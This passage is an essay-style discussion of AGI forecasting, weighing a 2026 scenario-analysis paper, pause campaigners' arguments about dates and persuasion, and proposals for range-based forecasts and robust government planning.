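By 2026 the argument had moved from whether AGI was a serious possibility to how soon it might come and how to prepare. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published that April, gives reasons both for and against funding more forecasts. It finds that forecasts made with different methods have all moved towards earlier dates, and that some credible forecasters expected AGI within one to four years. Governments that have to decide on laws and budgets can't ignore this. But the paper also calls the methods immature, and notes that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

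This disagreement is a good reason not to pay for more opinions about the same evidence, but a weaker reason not to collect new evidence. METR's study of Anthropic, for example, was useful even if forecasters overreacted to it, because people need to know how fast AI is improving for reasons besides predicting AGI.

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think the public and politicians already know enough. They say a good policy should make sense over a wide range of dates, and a strategy that changes with every new model is fragile. They also complain that people abandon good projects because the results would come after the median date, even though AI is as likely to arrive after that date as before it. The example of the two projects supports this complaint, since the long project can be the better choice even if the median date comes years before it ends.

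Their case is weaker on persuasion. A pause needs politicians to act, and if Brundage is right, few will act on a danger they think is decades away. Campaigners can answer that giving a date encourages people to quibble about the forecast instead of thinking about the danger, and that an alarming date may make people panic or give up.

The 2026 review suggests asking how to prepare for a range of possible futures instead of when AGI will arrive. It recommends plans that can pursue different aims as circumstances change, adapt to surprises, and survive shocks. Such plans still need a forecast, because a government can't prepare equally for every year from 2027 to 2100. The forecast needs to give a range of dates with rough probabilities instead of one year.

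Some of Brundage's readers wanted forecasters to spend their time instead on predicting when AI would acquire particular abilities, what share of the economy AI companies would make up by the time AGI arrived, and how important AI would be in politics by then. The answers would help a government decide what to prepare for as well as when. The questions about particular abilities may also be settled much sooner than the question of when AGI will arrive, so forecasters would find out whether they were any good at forecasting.
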